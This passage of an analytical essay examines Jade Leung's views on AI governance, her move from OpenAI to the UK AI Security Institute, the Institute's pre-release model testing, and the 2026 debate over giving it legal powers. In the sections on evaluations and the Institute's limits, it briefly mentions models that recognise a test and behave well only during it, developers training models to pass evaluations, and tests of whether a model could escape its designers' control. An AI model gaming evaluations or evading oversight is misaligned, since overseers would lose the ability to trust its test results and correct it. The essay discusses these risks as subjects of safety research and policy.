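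Google's reversal on weapons suggests that employees' victories can be temporary, as Leung expected. But AI workers can still organise across companies. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That many signatures doesn't guarantee influence. Google's employees won in 2018 by putting pressure on their employer, while the 2026 signatories appealed to a government, which makes sense if they think the state now has more power over the outcome than their managers do.

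### Predicting state control while recommending company leadership

Leung's thesis is consistent with her talk. Someone can believe that companies should lead while AI governance is taking shape and that states will take more control later, whether or not they do it well. But if states are about to step in, companies will lead only briefly, and their work will be useful mainly for giving governments something good to build on.

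Leung discussed what ought to happen in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), released the same month she submitted the thesis. She said she expected states to become much more involved "very soon", and worried that people in her field were paying too much attention to a few private labs. She saw good reasons to work with the labs, since they were building the technology, but thought people also favoured them because they were familiar, were less messy than governments and seemed to share the field's values. She called this focus "putting all our eggs in a couple of very, very limited baskets". She wasn't sure what to do instead, and did not want everyone to rush into discussions at the United Nations, where she saw "a lot of noise and very little signal".

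She still thought people could influence companies. She wanted a norm that developers are responsible for the effects of their technology in proportion to their power to shape it. This would affect how they divide money between safety and capabilities and what research they publish. As in the talk, she counted on the threat of regulation and on pressure from consumers and employees, though she thought employees were probably more effective because consumers were hard to coordinate. She also wanted people to reward companies for good behaviour instead of dismissing every attempt as public relations, while public institutions and civil society checked whether companies did what they said. The founders of the leading labs seemed sincere about safety, which helped, but she said relying on founders to be good people was "not a very robust strategy".

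Leung also said that companies governing themselves was "not sufficient" in the end, and that governments would have to turn some voluntary practices into law. She predicted that the US government would use export controls, but doubted that they would be the right tool. They had worked fairly well for weapons and other things "you could touch and see", but badly for software such as encryption, and she feared they would push countries into rival economic blocs. She may have been too pessimistic about chips, which are physical goods, but her doubts apply well to models that anyone can download.

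In 2019, Leung did not think governments were ready to write detailed AI policies. She wanted them to build technical expertise and better relationships with researchers and companies, and to watch for when voluntary efforts stopped being enough. But her historical work had made her worry about governments waiting too long, because they had usually passed major regulation after a frightening public failure, when they were least likely to write careful rules.

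## The case for a public body, and Leung's reasons for joining one

In 2023, her last year at OpenAI, Leung co-wrote two papers on subjects close to the work she would soon do in government. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) described how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that governments would have to regulate the companies building the most capable models.

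The papers have 21 and 24 authors, so not every sentence in them should be read as Leung's opinion. *Frontier AI Regulation* carries a note that neither its authors nor their employers necessarily endorse all its claims. The same note credits Leung, Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe with a significant part in writing the paper and setting its direction. She probably agreed with its main argument, though perhaps not with every power it discusses. Her part in the evaluation paper is less clear, but in February 2023 she and two others organised a workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities, and Shevlane and colleagues thanked the participants.

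### Testing models for extreme risks

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They proposed dangerous capability evaluations to test whether a model could cause such harm, for example by exploiting flaws in computer systems or helping someone obtain a weapon. They also proposed alignment evaluations to test whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, even if nobody asks it to.

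Before training a new model, developers would look for early warning signs in weaker models and try to forecast what the new one could do. They would then test the new model at intervals during training, before release, and after release as users found new things to do with it. Bad results might lead them to pause training, build a smaller model or not release the finished one. The paper also calls for tests by outside researchers and independent auditors, and suggests that a regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs. But it says outside tests can't replace a developer's own, because employees understand the model's design better and have fuller access to it.

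Tests can miss some of a model's capabilities. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps made it much more capable. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test. A developer could even train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, so Shevlane and colleagues suggested keeping some evaluations private. The risk of such cheating is a good reason to have a tester the developer does not control.

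### The limits of self-regulation

Companies could run such tests voluntarily, as Leung had hoped in 2018. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it unlikely to provide enough protection from frontier AI. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model after release. Models also spread quickly. Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the paper proposes oversight that starts during development.

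Under this proposal, governments would support a process in which developers, academics and consumer representatives wrote safety standards, some of which could later become law. Regulators would need to know what companies were building, and could find out through compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To enforce the standards, an authority could demand information, inspect sites, publicly name companies that broke the rules, fine them or bar them from the market. Its strongest power would be to require a licence before a company widely released a frontier model, and possibly before it developed one, much as drug companies already need permission to sell a new medicine.

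Anderljung and colleagues did not want governments to do all of this at once. They thought licensing could be too burdensome for the models of 2023, and would make sense only for the riskiest work, where weaker measures seemed inadequate. Like Leung in her talk, they worried that early rules would become rigid before people understood the technology. They also warned that companies could gain too much influence over a regulator that knew less than they did. As a remedy, they proposed that governments hire experts and update the rules often, which implies that the state should build its expertise before it regulates heavily.

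Some of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and licensing might help such companies by keeping out smaller competitors. The paper acknowledges that regulation can strengthen established companies and suggests subsidies to help small ones comply. The authors' conflict of interest is a reason to be careful about the licensing proposal. It gives less reason to doubt that self-regulation is insufficient, since that claim supports government restrictions on their own employers.

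### What Leung has said about her reasons

Leung explained her move in a September 2024 TIME profile by Billy Perrigo. She had taken a large pay cut to leave OpenAI, but said it was worth it for the chance to shape how AI systems are governed. She wanted "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people" to make the decisions, and said that by definition this had to happen outside the organisations developing the models.

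Leung's reason is mainly about legitimacy. The public does not choose the people who run companies, so her reason would still apply if companies behaved well and were better informed than any government. A questioner had made much the same point in 2018, when Leung admitted she had not worked out what recourse the public would have if a lab went wrong.

In this short remark, Leung did not specify which decisions she meant or whether the public body should be able to impose them by law. Taken literally, her description does not fit the AI Security Institute, which cannot stop a release. She may have meant that the Institute would inform the ministers who decide, or that it was a step towards something with more authority.

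In May 2026, when part of her job was to make the UK government faster, she described a different worry to The New York Times, in a story that also ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. She was kept up at night by "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments". This is the pacing problem, which she had used more than seven years earlier to argue that companies should lead. In the published remark, she did not say who should lead.

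A limited search found no interview, speech or post in which Leung revisits the 2018 talk or gives a fuller account of leaving OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's September 2026 announcement of her change of roles quoted Burnham and Narayan but not Leung. The best direct evidence is therefore two brief remarks she made to journalists, neither of which criticises OpenAI. Only the one in TIME is about why she moved.

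### How the Institute answers the doubts about states

In 2018, Leung doubted that governments had the expertise to lead. The UK has since shown that a government can acquire much of it. In June 2023, the technology department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. In May 2026, The Star put the AI Security Institute's staff at roughly 100, though the Institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff alone. The government had backed it with £360 million. The equivalent American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

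According to TIME, Leung helped staff the new organisation, and her main responsibility was designing and overseeing tests of whether models could help people carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Institute was also developing more speculative tests of whether a model could escape its designers' control.

She had also argued that labs see new results before anyone else. Testing models before release gives the government some of the same advantage. By September 2024 the Institute had completed two such tests, including one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leung told TIME that the Institute was "the best single place that you could go to" for evaluations across a range of frontier risks, though she was not a neutral judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), writing from outside the Institute, also assessed it favourably in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They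 credited its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities and noted that several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect.

The Institute's work on Anthropic's Mythos model is the best example of its speed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that the Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after the announcement. Officials could then start preparing defences before a parliament could have passed a law.

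The Institute's tests can be useful to the government even when they don't affect a release. In one test, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, the Institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. The Institute works with Britain's national security agencies, which need to know about such abilities whatever the developers decide.

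When the Institute's testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards, they tell the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads this work, told The New York Times that companies work with the Institute to strengthen their systems. Free expert testing gives them a practical reason to cooperate with a body that has no power over them. Still, The Star reported that the Institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, so further testing is still needed.

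### Pay, independence and what testers can see

Hiring experts is easier than keeping them. Apart from senior leaders, the Institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reported that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave. Geoffrey Irving, who had come from Google DeepMind, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it was his favourite job to date and that he thought the Institute had done a tremendous amount to sharpen discussion of AI risks inside government. But he was about to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit. He gave family reasons, and Leung left her full-time roles for personal reasons, so neither case shows that low pay drives people out, though both show that the government will have to keep recruiting at this level.

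Recruiting from AI companies also makes it harder for the Institute to be independent of them. Leung came from OpenAI, and Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic. Hogarth sold the stake after joining, which removed the most obvious conflict, but former employees may still have friends at a company they test or hope to work there again. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested protections for regulators, including rotating roles regularly and making staff wait before joining companies they had overseen. The Institute has to hire some people from the labs because many people who understand frontier models learned how they work there. It can also recruit from elsewhere. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

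A more technical objection is that the Institute's researchers are not told how companies train their leading models. They can observe what a model does without knowing how it came to do it. This matters most if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, a possibility the Institute is studying. Companies may also use a powerful model internally long before they release it, so a test shortly before release would come too late to prevent harm from that use.

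The Institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good reasons for secrecy about biological weapons, but it also makes it hard for voters to judge a body that is supposed to represent them.

### When the White House intervened

The Institute's biggest weakness is that companies can refuse to let it test their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

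Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. The Trump administration then changed its mind. On 12 October, The Straits Times, citing The Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that American developers could again share models with the Institute before release. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the restriction lasted 17 days.

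The 17-day gap was almost three times as long as the Institute took to publish its findings on Mythos. A powerful model could come out during a similar gap without the UK having tested it. The episode also supports Leung's 2018 point about borders, since one government interrupted another's access just by asking the companies based in its territory.

### The debate over legal powers

These events added to pressure for a British law. In an October 2026 article for PoliticsHome, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor asked whether the Institute was still fit for purpose and said it was treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

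The following month, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the Institute's work as "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. They identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, several of which match powers that Leung and her co-authors had discussed three years earlier.

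| Power discussed in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Gap the committee found in the UK (2026) |
|---|---|
| Demand information and inspect companies | No statutory power to access models |
| Audit companies against safety standards | No independent verification of safety claims |
| Make companies report serious accidents | No mandatory incident reporting |
| Protect whistleblowers | Insufficient protection |
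| Shut dangerous products out of the market | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

The committee also concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This is close to what Leung told TIME, but more specific about who would represent the public. Elected ministers would decide, with advice from experts. The Institute could then remain a scientific adviser while another body enforced the rules.

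A law would not solve everything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but the company might release it there late or not at all. If the US government told the company not to share the model, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments. A ban on British sales would achieve even less for models that anyone can download. The committee therefore wanted an international convention as well as domestic laws.

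Compulsion could also make companies less open, because a developer may be more willing to discuss a weakness with a tester that cannot fine it. This is a reason to keep the Institute separate from any regulator, but it is a weak argument against having one, especially now that companies have sometimes withheld models even without compulsion.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed work that would make the Institute less dependent on early access and useful even when a lab refused to cooperate. It could help private British firms become trusted testers, set the requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and lead research on ways to verify claims about AI and to trace what AI agents do. But private testers would need access to models too, and ministers would not learn from any of this work what an unreleased model could do.

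Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but more than two years later the UK still had no such law. Although the Institute has no legal powers, it has access to the Prime Minister. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day. Burnham told Parliament on the day it was published that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

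The Prime Minister's Office also announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that only legislation could let the Institute compel access. Until Parliament passes such legislation, companies can decide whether the Institute sees their models before release.
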